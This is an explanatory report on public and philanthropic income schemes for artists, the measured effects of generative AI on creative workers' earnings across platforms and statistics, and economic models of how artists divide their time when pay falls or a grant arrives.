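# Artist income schemes and human cultural production under generative AI

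## How artists earn a living and what income schemes do

Artist income schemes are government or foundation programmes that give artists money or insure them against losing income. They range from one-off grants to weekly payments, and several are much older than generative AI. Generative AI makes them more important because it can cheaply supply some of the work that clients used to commission from illustrators, composers and writers. If artists earn less from the market as a result, public or philanthropic money might keep them working. No scheme has yet operated during a large loss of income caused by AI, so the evidence comes from artists whose earnings were already low for other reasons.

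### What artists live on

Few artists earn a living from art alone. Researchers commonly divide artists' working time into three kinds. Arts work is time, paid or unpaid, spent making, performing or preparing creative work, including rehearsing or writing a novel without a commission. Arts-related work uses the same skills without producing new art, and teaching is the main example. Non-arts work is outside the arts and is usually done for income.

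The economist David Throsby and his colleagues have surveyed Australian artists in this way since the 1980s. Their latest study covered 637 practising professionals. These artists earned an average of A$54,500 before tax in 2021–22, of which less than half (A$23,200) came from creative work, A$15,300 from arts-related work and A$16,000 from non-arts work (Nicholson, *Creative work still doesn't pay the bills*, 2024). Their average income was 26% below the workforce average, according to *Major report shows economic conditions for artists at odds with the value* (2024) by Creative Australia, the public body that commissioned the study. Only 9% of artists worked full-time solely on their creative practice, down from 23% in 2016.

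British visual artists are in a similar position. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, surveyed 1,451 of them. Those whose main occupation is visual art earned a median of £12,500 a year from self-employment, according to CREATe's *New Report* (2024), compared with £34,963 for the median UK worker. In real terms, the artists' median fell by 47.5% between 2010 and 2023. Image generators reached the general public only in 2022, so they could not have affected earnings for most of that period. The lead researchers pointed to the pandemic and Brexit.

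Jarvis, Barker and Henry (2025), in *Understanding UK Artists' Livelihoods*, also found a figure of £12,500, but theirs is the median of all artistic income, including teaching, among 271 visual artists who answered an open call. Over half of them earned less than £5,000 from selling their work. The report treats sales as part of artistic income, artistic income as part of personal income, and personal income as part of household income. An artist can earn almost nothing from sales and still have a comfortable household income, for instance because a partner earns well. Anyone who claims that a scheme raised "artists' income" needs to specify which of these four they mean.

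Figures on artists also depend on whom researchers count as one. In *National Survey of Artists*, Rugg, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) counted Americans who practised an art as more than a hobby and for an audience beyond friends and family, and whom someone outside that circle regarded as an artist. This definition covered 18% of US adults. The National Endowment for the Arts, using official data on occupations, put artists at about 1.6% of the labour force in 2022. In the broader group, 37% had held two or more jobs in the past year, and those with any job earned a median of $15,000 from their main one. The definition a government chooses for an income scheme therefore affects both the scheme's cost and the kind of person it reaches.

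### Why the pay is low, irregular and unequal

Throsby argues that artists accept low pay because they get satisfaction from the work. If so, they keep selling art at prices that would drive most workers out of an occupation, and clients have little reason to pay more. In Chicago, the MacArthur Foundation (2026) found that creative workers earned about $18,200 a year less than other workers of similar education, demographic background and employment status, so a lack of education does not fully explain their low pay.

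Artists' income is irregular because clients and companies usually hire them for a single project, such as a cast for one production or an illustrator for one book. In Australia, 78% of artists are freelance or self-employed in their creative work. Their non-arts work, which used to steady their income, has also shifted towards freelancing. Creative Australia puts the freelance or self-employed share in that work at 56%, up from 26% in the previous survey. In Britain, Artquest, a support programme for artists at University of the Arts London, found that the share of artists who earned regularly from their practice fell from 49% in 2022 to 30% in 2024.

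French payroll records show most clearly how unequal the sector is, although they are old. *L'emploi salarié dans le spectacle en 2008* (Gouyon, 2011) covers everyone who worked at least one hour as an employee in live performance, film or broadcasting. In live performance, 5% of employees did 22% of the hours and received 32% of the pay, including unemployment benefit. About a fifth worked fewer than 100 hours in the year. Reputation probably explains part of this inequality, because directors with short schedules rehire people who have proved reliable. Recording increases inequality in music and film, because one performance can reach any number of people.

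Australian artists earned a mean of A$23,200 from creative work, but just under half made less than A$10,000. A fall in market income would therefore affect artists very unevenly. A full-time illustrator could lose a living, while a poet who teaches might lose a few hundred dollars and have no reason to stop writing. Artists like the poet are far more common, at least in the Australian data, and a scheme that replaces lost sales would do little for them because what they lack is time.

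### Four instruments

**Project grants** pay for a particular piece of work. An artist or company applies to an arts council, local authority or foundation, and a panel compares the proposal with others. Rugg and colleagues found that 20% of American artists had received a grant, award, fellowship, residency or something similar in the past year. A grant can make an ambitious work possible, but it ends with the project and gives the artist little basis for planning the year after. Expected grants can also arrive late. The Irish Times' *Grants for Northern Ireland artists withheld amid financial uncertainty* (2026) reports that recipients were waiting for clarity about money that funders had held back, and that one writer described the effect on mental health as severe.

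**Guaranteed income** is a regular cash payment with no work requirement, which a government or foundation makes to a chosen group for a set time. Recipients get the same amount however much they sell. Through its Basic Income for the Arts (BIA), the Irish state pays €325 a week to 2,000 artists, chosen by lottery from applicants who can prove a professional practice. A foundation-backed lottery in New York selected among artists in financial need. Irish recipients do have to keep working as artists. Under the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application*, they must show every year that they still have an active professional practice or lose their place, though nobody sets their hours or judges their work.

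**Unemployment insurance adapted to short contracts** covers the gaps between jobs. Ordinary unemployment insurance suits people who lose one long job, and it reaches few artists. Only about 4% of the American artists in the survey by Rugg and colleagues had received unemployment income in the past year, although nearly half of those with jobs had held a temporary one. France has special rules for intermittents, the performers and technicians whom employers hire on successive short contracts. Two supplements to the national insurance agreement, annex 8 for technicians and annex 10 for performers, provide benefits for days without work to those who have worked at least 507 hours within 12 months. The national unemployment insurance system funds these benefits, mainly from contributions on wages across the economy. Painters and novelists who sell their work and have no employer get nothing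 from the scheme, and neither do actors who run out of contracts before reaching 507 hours. The French system therefore protects artists well against irregular work but less well against a lasting shortage of it.

**Levies** on businesses that use art fund support for artists, as they have long done in Germany. According to *Verfassungsrechtliche Beurteilung der Künstlersozialabgabe als Sozialversicherungsbeitrag und als Sonderabgabe* (2026), a legal analysis by the German parliament's research service, self-employed artists and writers qualify for pension, health and long-term care insurance if they work commercially, on a lasting basis, and employ no more than one person. They pay half the contributions. The federal state covers 20%, and companies that market or exploit art cover the remaining 30% through a levy, set at 4.9% for 2026, on the fees they pay self-employed artists.

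The artist receives cheaper insurance and no cash. In an example from the Künstlersozialkasse, the fund that administers the system, someone who expects to earn €12,000 in a year pays €93 a month towards a pension, which is half the full contribution. Officials set the levy rate by dividing the money the fund still needs by the fees they expect companies to pay, according to the Bundesregierung's *Künstlersozialabgabe-Verordnung 2027* (2026), the federal government's draft regulation for a 5.0% rate in 2027. A weakness of this method is that it can make hiring a human artist slightly more expensive just as demand is falling. If the fund needed €50 million and companies paid €1 billion in fees, the rate would be 5%. If fees fell to €800 million and the need stayed the same, the rate would have to rise to 6.25%. In practice the need would fall somewhat too, because contributions follow artists'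 incomes.

### What counts as success

Researchers have judged these schemes mainly on output, retention and wellbeing. Output is the amount of art people make, measured in hours of arts work or in finished works. Retention is the share of artists still working in the arts after a given time. Wellbeing is how people say they are doing, for example their satisfaction, anxiety or low mood. The Irish scheme's stated aims relate to all three. They include keeping talent in the sector by reducing artists' need for outside work, and countering the harm unstable earnings do to their mental health.

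A larger concern is the creative base, meaning the people with the skill, time and means to keep making cultural work. Retention is the closest measure of it, but the two can diverge. In *New research lays bare the harsh realities facing artists and arts workers*, McQuilten, Powell and colleagues (2025) found that Australian workers were abandoning the visual arts, largely because of unstable employment, low pay and lack of support. Yet Throsby estimates that the number of practising artists across all art forms in Australia has stayed at slightly under 50,000, and he suggests that younger artists may have replaced older ones. A stable number of artists can therefore hide a loss of experience. Some people also keep the title of artist but no longer have time to practise.

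More hours or more works do not by themselves show better culture. A composer may spend a hundred hours on a piece she rightly throws away. A payment might lead a novelist to spend four years on one book instead of two years each on two, and a count of works would make that payment look like a failure. Counts are even less reliable now that artists with generative tools can finish more pieces with less arts work. People also disagree about whom a payment keeps in the field. Those who would otherwise leave include artists whose work audiences do not want and artists whose work audiences have not yet learned to want, and a survey of hours cannot distinguish between them. The Irish application survey covers time use, income, working conditions and wellbeing, which a government can measure, but its guidelines do not list artistic quality among the topics.

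### Why a control group matters

Artists who receive a payment may report more arts work after three years than before for reasons unrelated to the payment. A third of Australian artists had still not returned to their pre-pandemic hours when Throsby and Petetskaya surveyed them, so hours would have risen under any scheme that began around then as theatres reopened. Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants does not solve the problem, because panels choose the more promising applicants, who would probably have done better anyway.

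A lottery deals with both difficulties. Everyone in it has applied and qualified, and chance alone decides who receives the payment. Researchers compare the recipients, called the treatment group, with similar people who do not receive it, called the control group. Both groups live through the same reopening or slump. Ireland's control group consisted of 1,000 eligible applicants who did not receive the payment, according to the Government of Ireland's *Groundbreaking Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme grants awarded*. Baker (2026) notes in *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts* that they received a small sum for taking part. A lottery of this size cannot show how the market would respond if every artist in the country received the money.

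The control group also shows how many artists would have stopped without the payment. In an invented example, after three years of falling sales, 80 of every 100 artists with a payment are still working in the arts, compared with 65 of every 100 without one. Measured against the starting point, the payment looks like a failure, since a fifth of its recipients have left. Measured against the control group, it has kept 15 in every 100 who would have left, and has also paid 65 who would have stayed anyway. To find out whether payments keep people making art when market income falls, studies need to measure this gap in a falling market.

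## What market data and surveys show about generative AI and creative income

Generative AI has taken paid work from some creative freelancers, mainly in writing, translation and design, but economists have not found a general fall in artists' earnings. On one large freelancing platform, posts for writing jobs fell by about 30% relative to work less exposed to AI in the eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. US government statistics up to 2024 show no such drop in pay among artists in the most exposed occupations. Both findings can be true, because artists earn only a small part of their income through platforms, and heavy losses for a few people may barely change an occupation's average. Most of the data end in 2023 or 2024, and AI tools have become far more capable since then, so losses today are probably larger than those economists have measured.

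Artists can lose income to AI in three ways: clients can use AI instead of commissioning work, clients can pay less for the work they still commission, and buyers and audiences can divide their attention among many more works, so that each artist sells less. Counting job posts detects lost commissions but not price cuts, and counting streams doesn't measure fees, so most studies measure only part of the loss.

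These studies also lack the kind of control group a lottery provides, because AI tools reached everyone at about the same time. Economists instead compare trades that AI can do with trades that it mostly cannot, before and after a tool came out. If job posts for writers fall by 30% and those for video editors fall by 10%, they attribute the 20-point difference to AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if posts in both trades would have changed at the same rate without AI.

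### Lost commissions on freelance platforms

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, studied nearly 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a leading global freelancing platform, which they do not name. They sorted the posts by the skills clients asked for and used data entry, video services and audio services as the comparison group. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, software and engineering had fallen 21% relative to that group. Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell 17% after image generators such as Midjourney arrived.

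In a 2024 draft of the paper, Demirci and colleagues report that posts fell by 30% for writing, 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling. The figure for writing is relative to three comparison trades. Weekly posts per country fell by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale for writing and by about 0.13 for the comparison trades, and the difference of 0.36 corresponds to a 30% fall.

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. Data entry made up about two-thirds of the posts in that group, but the calculation gives it the same weight as audio services, which made up less than a tenth. Data entry also shrank faster than the other two categories. Measured against data entry alone, the same averages imply a fall of about 22% for writing and only about 10% for graphic design. These figures could be too low, since clients may also have used ChatGPT for some data entry. Demand for both trades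 fell on either measure, but the size of the fall in graphic design is much less certain than the headline figure suggests.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses data on about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading got 2% fewer jobs a month than those in less exposed occupations and earned 5.2% less on the platform. Freelancers in design and art had almost identical losses after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The average freelancer earned around $200 a month through Upwork, so a 5% loss comes to about $10 a month.

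The 2% fall in jobs and the 21% fall in posts measure different things. As few as a quarter of the posts in the data of Demirci and colleagues ended in a hire, so many of the lost posts might never have led to paid work. Hui and colleagues could see only freelancers who still had an active profile in April 2023. Their figures likely understate the damage, because they leave out anyone who had closed an account, and those who stayed shared the remaining work. They also could not see work outside Upwork, although they cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers use several platforms at once.

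Hui and colleagues found some evidence that the best freelancers, as measured by past earnings, reviews and hourly rates, lost more than the rest. In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, their later summary for Brookings, they suggest that AI tools let weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of the best, so clients see less reason to pay for a reputation. They add that the losses were still growing six to eight months after the tools came out. If this pattern holds beyond Upwork, AI threatens experienced creative workers as well as beginners.

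*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a paper on AI in online labour markets, summarises work by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand for writing and translation fell most sharply for short jobs. Novices also lost work in fields where AI raised demand for skilled people. Freelancers often build up a record through short jobs, so a decline in these jobs could mean that fewer people become established. None of these studies runs long enough to test that.

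Translators began losing work before generative AI. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their analysis because tools such as Google Translate had already changed the trade, and Hui and colleagues cite research showing that Google's system had reduced translators' employment. ChatGPT made things worse. *AI and Jobs* (2023), a study of an online freelance platform, found that the volume of work and earnings fell significantly in translation and localisation, while both rose in web development.

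The researchers explain this contrast with an inflection point. While an AI tool is weaker than a professional, each improvement helps the professional work faster. Once the tool is good enough for clients to use alone, each further improvement takes work away from the professional. They tested this idea by comparing the effects of ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0. In some markets freelancers lost from both versions, and in others they gained from 3.5 but lost from 4.0. A trade that looked safe in 2023 may therefore have passed the inflection point since, which is a reason to treat older findings of "no effect" with caution.

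### Lower prices

There is less evidence on prices. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a Chinese platform where clients outsource artwork. They treated the leak of an image generator as a natural experiment, since neither clients nor artists could have prepared for it, and found that prices fell. The platform serves one country and one kind of commission, so the result applies best to similar made-to-order illustration.

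On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, by contrast, the remaining posts in exposed trades offered higher pay and asked for more complex work. But average pay per job can rise while total income falls. Suppose clients commission ten logos at $50 each and two full brand designs at $500 each. Designers receive $1,500 in all, an average of $125 per job. If clients then make the logos with AI, the average rises to $500, but designers receive only $1,000. An official index of fees would miss this loss.

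Freelancers who adopt AI may still lose income. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi platform freelancers, describes an "adoption bind": freelancers use AI to work faster, and prices then come to reflect the faster pace. It cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%. If a ten-hour job at $200 becomes a six-hour job and the client cuts the fee in proportion to $120, the freelancer still earns $20 an hour but needs two-thirds more jobs to keep the same monthly income, in a market where the number of jobs is falling. Thirty interviews in one country cannot show how common this is. These freelancers also have little power to hold out for the old fee, because their market has far more workers than jobs.

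### A stock-image site that admitted AI images

Stock-image sites license ready-made pictures to businesses, journalists and bloggers. In December 2022 one of the largest began accepting AI-generated images if contributors labelled them, but for copyright reasons it still banned AI-generated pictures of real brands. The ban allowed an unusually good comparison. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares 1,445 ordinary markets with 395 brand markets covered by the ban, using search terms such as "road rage" or "tennis ball" to define small markets. The data cover about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists.

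After the site began allowing AI images, the number of artists active each month rose by 88%, the number of new images by 78%, and total sales by 39%. The gains went to AI images. The number of artists contributing non-AI images fell by about 23%, they uploaded around 800 fewer images a month, and their sales fell substantially. In the smallest markets, production shifted almost completely to AI.

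The site sets one price for all images, so artists could lose income only through fewer sales. Since images rose by 78% and sales by only 39%, sales per new image fell by roughly 22%. Even artists who took up AI had to produce more to earn as much as before. Each sale also brings in little. In one example from the paper, a subscriber pays $30 a month for ten images and an artist receives about $1 for each image used.

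Human artists fared better in markets for pictures of people. Goldberg and Lam connect this with the site's requirement that the person shown sign a release, which is harder to obtain for an AI-generated face. This suggests that legal rules can preserve some human work, although photographs of people may also just be better than AI-generated images of them.

The study lacked direct sales data and used a proxy, whether an image had ever sold. The brand markets are an imperfect comparison because, before the change, 82% of new images sold in them, compared with 24% elsewhere. Some of the artists who stopped uploading conventional images may have switched to AI instead of leaving. Stock images are among the easiest creative goods to replace, since a buyer who needs a picture of someone filling up a car rarely cares who made it.

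### Competition for attention

Many artists use the internet to find an audience first and paying customers later. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a large platform for anime and manga-style art. They looked at established creators who did not adopt AI as their main tool, which was most of them. After a leading image generator came out, illustrators uploaded significantly fewer works, and their posts attracted fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected, probably because a comic's images have to match in style and early generators did this badly.

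Kim and colleagues also found evidence that competition caused the decline. Illustrators who drew characters from franchises such as Pokémon cut their uploads more where AI images of the same franchise were more numerous. The more exposed illustrators also began to avoid tags common on AI images and to draw from a wider range of franchises. The data do not include income, so they cannot show whether illustrators who posted less earned less from fans or found paid work elsewhere.

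Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found a similar decline on another site, DeviantArt, but with a different possible cause. The study compared digital artists who did not use AI with makers of artisan crafts, whose physical objects an image generator cannot produce. Digital artists published 21% fewer works after the site introduced its own generator in November 2022. On the same day, DeviantArt also began to include members' art in AI training data by default. Some artists may have stopped posting to keep their work out of that data, and not because they had lost their audience or stopped making art.

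Uploads of AI-generated music have risen sharply, but its share of listening remains small. The French streaming service Deezer was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day when it introduced its detection tool in January 2025, and more than 30,000 later that year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*. In October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, or more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, up from about 0.5% in 2025.

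Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone used software or paid accounts to play the tracks and collect royalties. If the same share applied now, real listeners' streams of these tracks would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Where services divide royalties by streams and catch the fraud, human musicians would lose less than half a percent of their streaming income.

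Other services may look different for two reasons. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, which limits their audience, and it will soon let users hide them from search results. It also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in presenting AI music as a serious problem. The sound of AI tracks does not seem to put listeners off. In a survey by the polling company Ipsos that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries could not tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. AI music's share of real listening could be much higher on a service that recommended it freely.

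Streaming figures also leave out the music that businesses license. They don't show the income a composer loses when a café, an advertiser or a video producer generates a background track instead of licensing one.

### What artists report

Interviews and surveys can reach people whom platform data miss, including those who find work through agents or personal contacts. For *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, the sociologists Petre and Ticona spent a year questioning book authors, screenwriters, voice actors and visual artists, and they describe creative workers wondering whether paid creative work has a future. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) focuses on artists whose professional status the researchers had verified, because earlier work often treated "artists" as a single group. It cites an analysis of social media posts in which artists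 discussed lower income, fewer jobs and more stress. Some also said that audiences had begun to suspect their work was AI-generated, a harm that job counts would not show.

Such accounts explain how losses happen but are a poor measure of how many artists have lost income, because those who have are more likely to respond. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 illustrators have lost work to AI. If 30% of those 200 answer a questionnaire and only 10% of the others do, 60 of the 140 replies will report a loss. The published figure would be 43%, although the true figure is 20%. A high response rate or a random sample reduces this problem, and an open call on social media makes it worse.

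The same research cites a survey of managers and leaders in arts industries, in which many firms expected AI to reduce the labour they need. Managers' plans are a better guide to future hiring than artists' fears, but companies often change their plans.

### Official statistics

If losses as large as those on freelance platforms had spread through the arts, they should show up in national data. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, the economist Makridis looked for them in American statistics from 2017 to 2024. He ranked artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that a large language model could do or help with, then compared the more exposed occupations with the less exposed. In wage data reported by employers, earnings in the two groups moved similarly. The estimated effect of exposure was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

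Makridis found weaker signs of trouble in employment. Some highly exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023, though the differences were modest and varied with the method. In *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a summary of the same research, he argues that damage would appear in employment first, since companies can hire fewer people long before they cut wages.

Household data, which also cover freelancers, show a slightly different pattern. Artists in exposed occupations earned a little more in 2023, and the gain faded somewhat in 2024, while their working hours rose more clearly and stayed high. Makridis suggests that AI may lead people to try more versions of a piece without being paid for the extra time. If hours rose by more than earnings, hourly pay fell, and annual income figures would not show this. But the rise in hours began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only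 on 30 November of that year, so something else must have started it. Recovery from the pandemic is an obvious candidate.

Makridis's ranking has a serious limitation because it measures exposure to language models, while an illustrator's main competitor is an image generator. Occupations that image or music generators threaten could therefore count as less exposed, which would shrink the gap he was trying to measure. Statistics of this kind also follow occupations rather than individuals, so an illustrator who gives up and becomes a full-time teacher drops out of the artists' average, which may even rise.

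Average artist income can also look steady despite steep losses on platforms, because online commissions may be a small share of that income. If artists earned a tenth of their income from the kinds of short online commissions that AI now replaces, and lost a fifth of that work, their total income would fall by 2%. That drop would be hard to distinguish from noise in a household survey, but the few artists who lived entirely on such commissions would have lost a fifth of their income.

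Employment in US film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting fell after late 2022, while average employment in other industries rose. These findings come from *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (2026), which uses US Census Bureau data from 2018 to 2024. Palmedo, Lutes and Safner state that they have not shown AI to be the cause. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, which must have reduced film employment, and these industries include software publishers, whose hiring has little to do with art. The data also cover only payroll jobs and leave out independent creators and the performing arts, where many of the people who might apply for an income scheme work.

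### Revenue forecasts

The largest numbers in public debate come from a forecast that CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies representing more than five million creators, commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024) estimates that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. Music creators would lose €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years, according to PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024). PMP Strategy expects AI output to capture around 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which license background tracks to advertisers and producers.

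The forecast 24% loss compares creators' income in 2028 with what they would earn that year without generative AI, not with their income today. If the €4 billion loss is 24%, creators would receive nearly €17 billion without AI and nearly €13 billion with it. If music revenue grows strongly in the meantime, creators could earn more in 2028 than in 2024 even if the forecast is right.

To estimate lost revenue, the consultants also had to assume the most important number, the share of AI work that would replace human work rather than add to it. Goldberg and Lam found that total sales on the stock-image site rose by 39%, so some of the AI images sold to buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing. A forecast that counted every AI sale as a lost human sale would therefore overstate the damage. CISAC campaigns for stronger protection of creators' rights, so it has a reason to prefer high estimates,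 though this does not make the estimate wrong.

Two years into the five-year forecast, genuine listening to AI music on Deezer is probably below half a percent of streams, which gives little support to the prediction of a large loss of streaming income by 2028. Deezer's figures don't test the forecast for music libraries, whose customers are businesses that need cheap, suitable music and have no attachment to a particular musician.

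### Which occupations are most exposed

The evidence points to translators and writers of routine commercial text as the most exposed. Studies of several platforms found losses in this work, and job posts fell most steeply for writing. Stock illustration is close behind, since Goldberg and Lam observed human contributors leaving the market. Commissioned illustration and graphic design come next. The signs of decline there are consistent, but its size is less certain. Library music probably belongs near the top, but the case for this is based on a forecast and on its resemblance to stock images, and nobody has measured the loss as economists have for writing.

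In all of these trades the customer buys a finished file, usually for a practical purpose, and can judge it without knowing who made it. Artists are safer where the work has to stay consistent over a long sequence, as in comics, or where a client wants a complex project and someone accountable for it. The job posts that remained on freelance platforms were harder and better paid, which reflects the second kind of protection. Both kinds depend on the current limits of AI tools, so they may not last.

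Live performers are the least exposed, because their audience has paid to watch a person. On the 0-to-1 index that Makridis used, dancers score about 0.04, actors 0.18, craft artists and choreographers just under 0.3, animators 0.54, and music directors and composers 0.70. The scores reflect tasks that a language model could help with, so they are only a rough guide to competition from music and image generators. A composer with a high score may only get help with paperwork and arrangements.

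The index can mislead about voice actors. They are performers by training and may share the low score for actors, but they sell recordings, which a speech generator can imitate and a client can buy without meeting anyone. AI can hardly replace a stage actor's live performances, but it can already do the audiobook narration that an actor may rely on to pay the rent. Musicians' work is similarly split between concerts and recordings.

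## What economic theory predicts when artists' pay falls or a grant arrives

An actor who loses audiobook narration to a speech generator can take more shifts in a café, live on less, or give up acting. Her choice, and whether a grant would change it, depends on what she wants from work. In the standard economic model of labour supply, people work to earn money and would rather have the time off. In the work-preference model, which David Throsby developed in 1994, artists want to make art and do other work only to meet their needs. Both models predict that a grant would lead the actor to cut her café shifts, but she would take the time off under the standard model and spend it on acting under the work-preference model.

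### The standard model

In the standard model, a person divides a fixed amount of time between work and leisure. Noonan and Woronkowicz, in *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, write the problem as maximising

U(x, λ), subject to px = w(1 − λ) + V

U is utility, the economists' term for how well a person's wants are met. The quantity of goods bought is x, their price is p, the share of time taken as leisure is λ, the wage is w, and unearned income, such as a grant, is V. When V rises, the person can afford more goods and more leisure. Most people want more of both as they get richer, so they use part of the grant to work less. Noonan and Woronkowicz cite an American experiment in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a control group that received $50 a month.

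The model does not clearly predict whether people will work more or less after a pay cut. Lower pay makes them poorer, which is a reason to work more, but they also lose less income by taking an hour off.

Many artists, however, spend half their working time on the job that pays less. In *The Time Allocation and Earnings of Artists*, Robinson and Montgomery (2000) analysed 1,218 American artists from a 1989 survey who had both arts and non-arts work. These artists spent about 25 hours a week on each, but earned an average of $5.66 an hour from art and $17.38 from their other work. If they had cared only about money and leisure, they would have given up the art.

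### The work-preference model

Throsby's *A Work-Preference Model of Artist Behaviour* (1994) departs from the assumption that work is simply a means to income. In his model, an artist's utility depends on the goods she buys and on the time she spends on arts work, Lₐ:

U = U(x, Lₐ)

Leisure drops out because Throsby holds total working time fixed and considers only how the artist divides it. If that total is 1, arts work pays wₐ and non-arts work pays wₙ, her budget equation is

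wₐLₐ + wₙ(1 − Lₐ) = px

She also faces a subsistence constraint, a minimum income M that she must reach before she can choose freely how to spend her working time. An artist devoted entirely to art does just enough non-arts work to reach M and gives the rest of her time to art. Replacing px with M and solving for Lₐ gives (wₙ − M)/(wₙ − wₐ), the formula that Rengers and Madden (2000) set out in *Living Art*. For a week of T hours and a weekly grant G, it becomes

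Lₐ = (wₙT + G − M) / (wₙ − wₐ)

The top of the fraction is the money she would have to spare if she spent every working hour outside the arts and collected the grant. The bottom is the pay she gives up for each hour of art. The result is the number of hours of art she can afford.

A grant therefore raises arts hours by G/(wₙ − wₐ) and cuts non-arts hours by the same amount. In the standard model, a grant gives the artist no reason to work more at anything. Both models predict that non-arts hours fall, so a study that measured only those could not tell the models apart. Their predictions differ for arts hours and total hours.

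If arts pay falls, she does less art, because each hour of it costs her more in lost income. If non-arts pay falls, she also does less art, because she needs more hours at the café to reach M. A pay rise at the café makes her work fewer hours there. Papandrea and Albon (2004) reach the same result in *A Model of Employment in the Arts*.

The formula applies only to artists who need a second job, whose second job pays better than art, and who could live on that job alone. An artist who earns more than M from full-time art does not change her hours when her pay changes a little. For example, an illustrator who needs €500 a week and earns €700 from full-time art can lose €200 before she has to look for other work, so a survey of working hours would not show the first €200 of her weekly losses to AI.

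### A worked example

For example, suppose an artist has 40 working hours a week, needs €500 a week and pays no tax. She earns €20 an hour outside the arts and €10 from art, and can spend at most 30 hours on art, perhaps because she shares a studio. The formula gives (800 − 500)/(20 − 10) = 30 hours of art, which earn her €300, and she earns the other €200 in the remaining 10 hours. The table shows what happens when her pay falls.

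| Arts pay per hour | Non-arts pay per hour | Weekly arts hours without a grant | Weekly grant needed for 30 arts hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €20 | 30 | none |
| €5 | €20 | 20 | €150 |
| €0 | €20 | 15 | €300 |
| €0 | €15 | about 7 | €350 |

If pay for art halves, the artist spends 10 fewer hours a week on art and 10 more in her other job. A weekly grant of €150 reverses this because it equals the pay she would lose on 30 hours of art. If art pays nothing, she needs a weekly grant of €300 to return to her original hours, though she would still make art for 15 hours a week without one.

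In the last row, her other job also pays €5 an hour less, and her unpaid art falls from 15 hours to about 7. The grant needed to restore 30 hours of art rises to €350, because she now earns €50 less from the 10 hours she still works outside the arts. At €12.50 an hour, she would need all 40 hours to cover her costs and would have no time for art. If she could find no work outside the arts, the grant would have to cover the full €500.

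A grant can therefore replace lost arts income, but it must be larger if AI also cuts the pay from second jobs. A novelist may also work as a copywriter and a painter as a graphic designer, and these are among the trades where clients have cut back most. Rengers and Madden suggest that artists' non-arts earnings may be the largest single subsidy to the arts, larger than the support from governments, arts councils and foundations. If so, a fall in pay for second jobs could harm the arts even if nobody stopped buying art.

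A fixed grant also pays for fewer extra hours of art as arts pay falls. An extra hour costs the artist €10 in the first row and €20 in the third, so the same €150 covers half as many. In this example, a grant helps her maintain her arts hours once her pay falls. Before then she already spends the maximum 30 hours on art, so a grant would add none and would instead let her spend more money or work less at her other job.

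### Do artists respond to pay like other workers?

The formula describes what Robinson and Montgomery call the strong version of Throsby's model, in which the artist makes as much art as she can afford. In the weak version, she enjoys making art but weighs it against money, and stops when another hour of it is worth less to her than the pay she would give up. When non-arts pay rises, she gives up more money for each hour of art, so she may spend less time on it.

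Robinson and Montgomery found support for the weak version. A 10% rise in non-arts pay was associated with 3.3% fewer arts hours, and a 10% rise in arts pay with 4.5% more. The artists in their sample earned about $25,000 a year on average in 1988, so many were probably well above subsistence and able to weigh one job against the other. The sample was drawn mainly through artists' organisations and isn't random.

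The difference matters most if AI lowers pay in second jobs. In the strong version, artists would then have less time for art. Robinson and Montgomery's estimates imply that they would be poorer but make more art, because they would give up less pay by leaving the other job.

Even if artists respond to pay, Throsby's prediction about grants can still hold. In the same study, artists whose partner provided their health insurance spent 15% more hours on art and 26% fewer on other work. Robinson and Montgomery treat the insurance as a sign of the partner's income, which works rather like a grant. But couples may have arranged their jobs around the art, so the comparison does not prove that a grant would have the same effect.

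Rengers and Madden tested the model on Australian survey data from the early 1990s and got a different result for non-arts pay. Among artists with both kinds of work, a doubling of non-arts pay went with 2.6 more arts hours a week for creators, such as writers and painters, and 3.1 more for performers. That fits the strong version, but non-arts hours fell by 9.4 for creators and 7.8 for performers, so only about 28% of the hours creators freed and 40% of those performers freed went into art. If artists use a grant in the same way, it will restore fewer hours of art than the formula implies.

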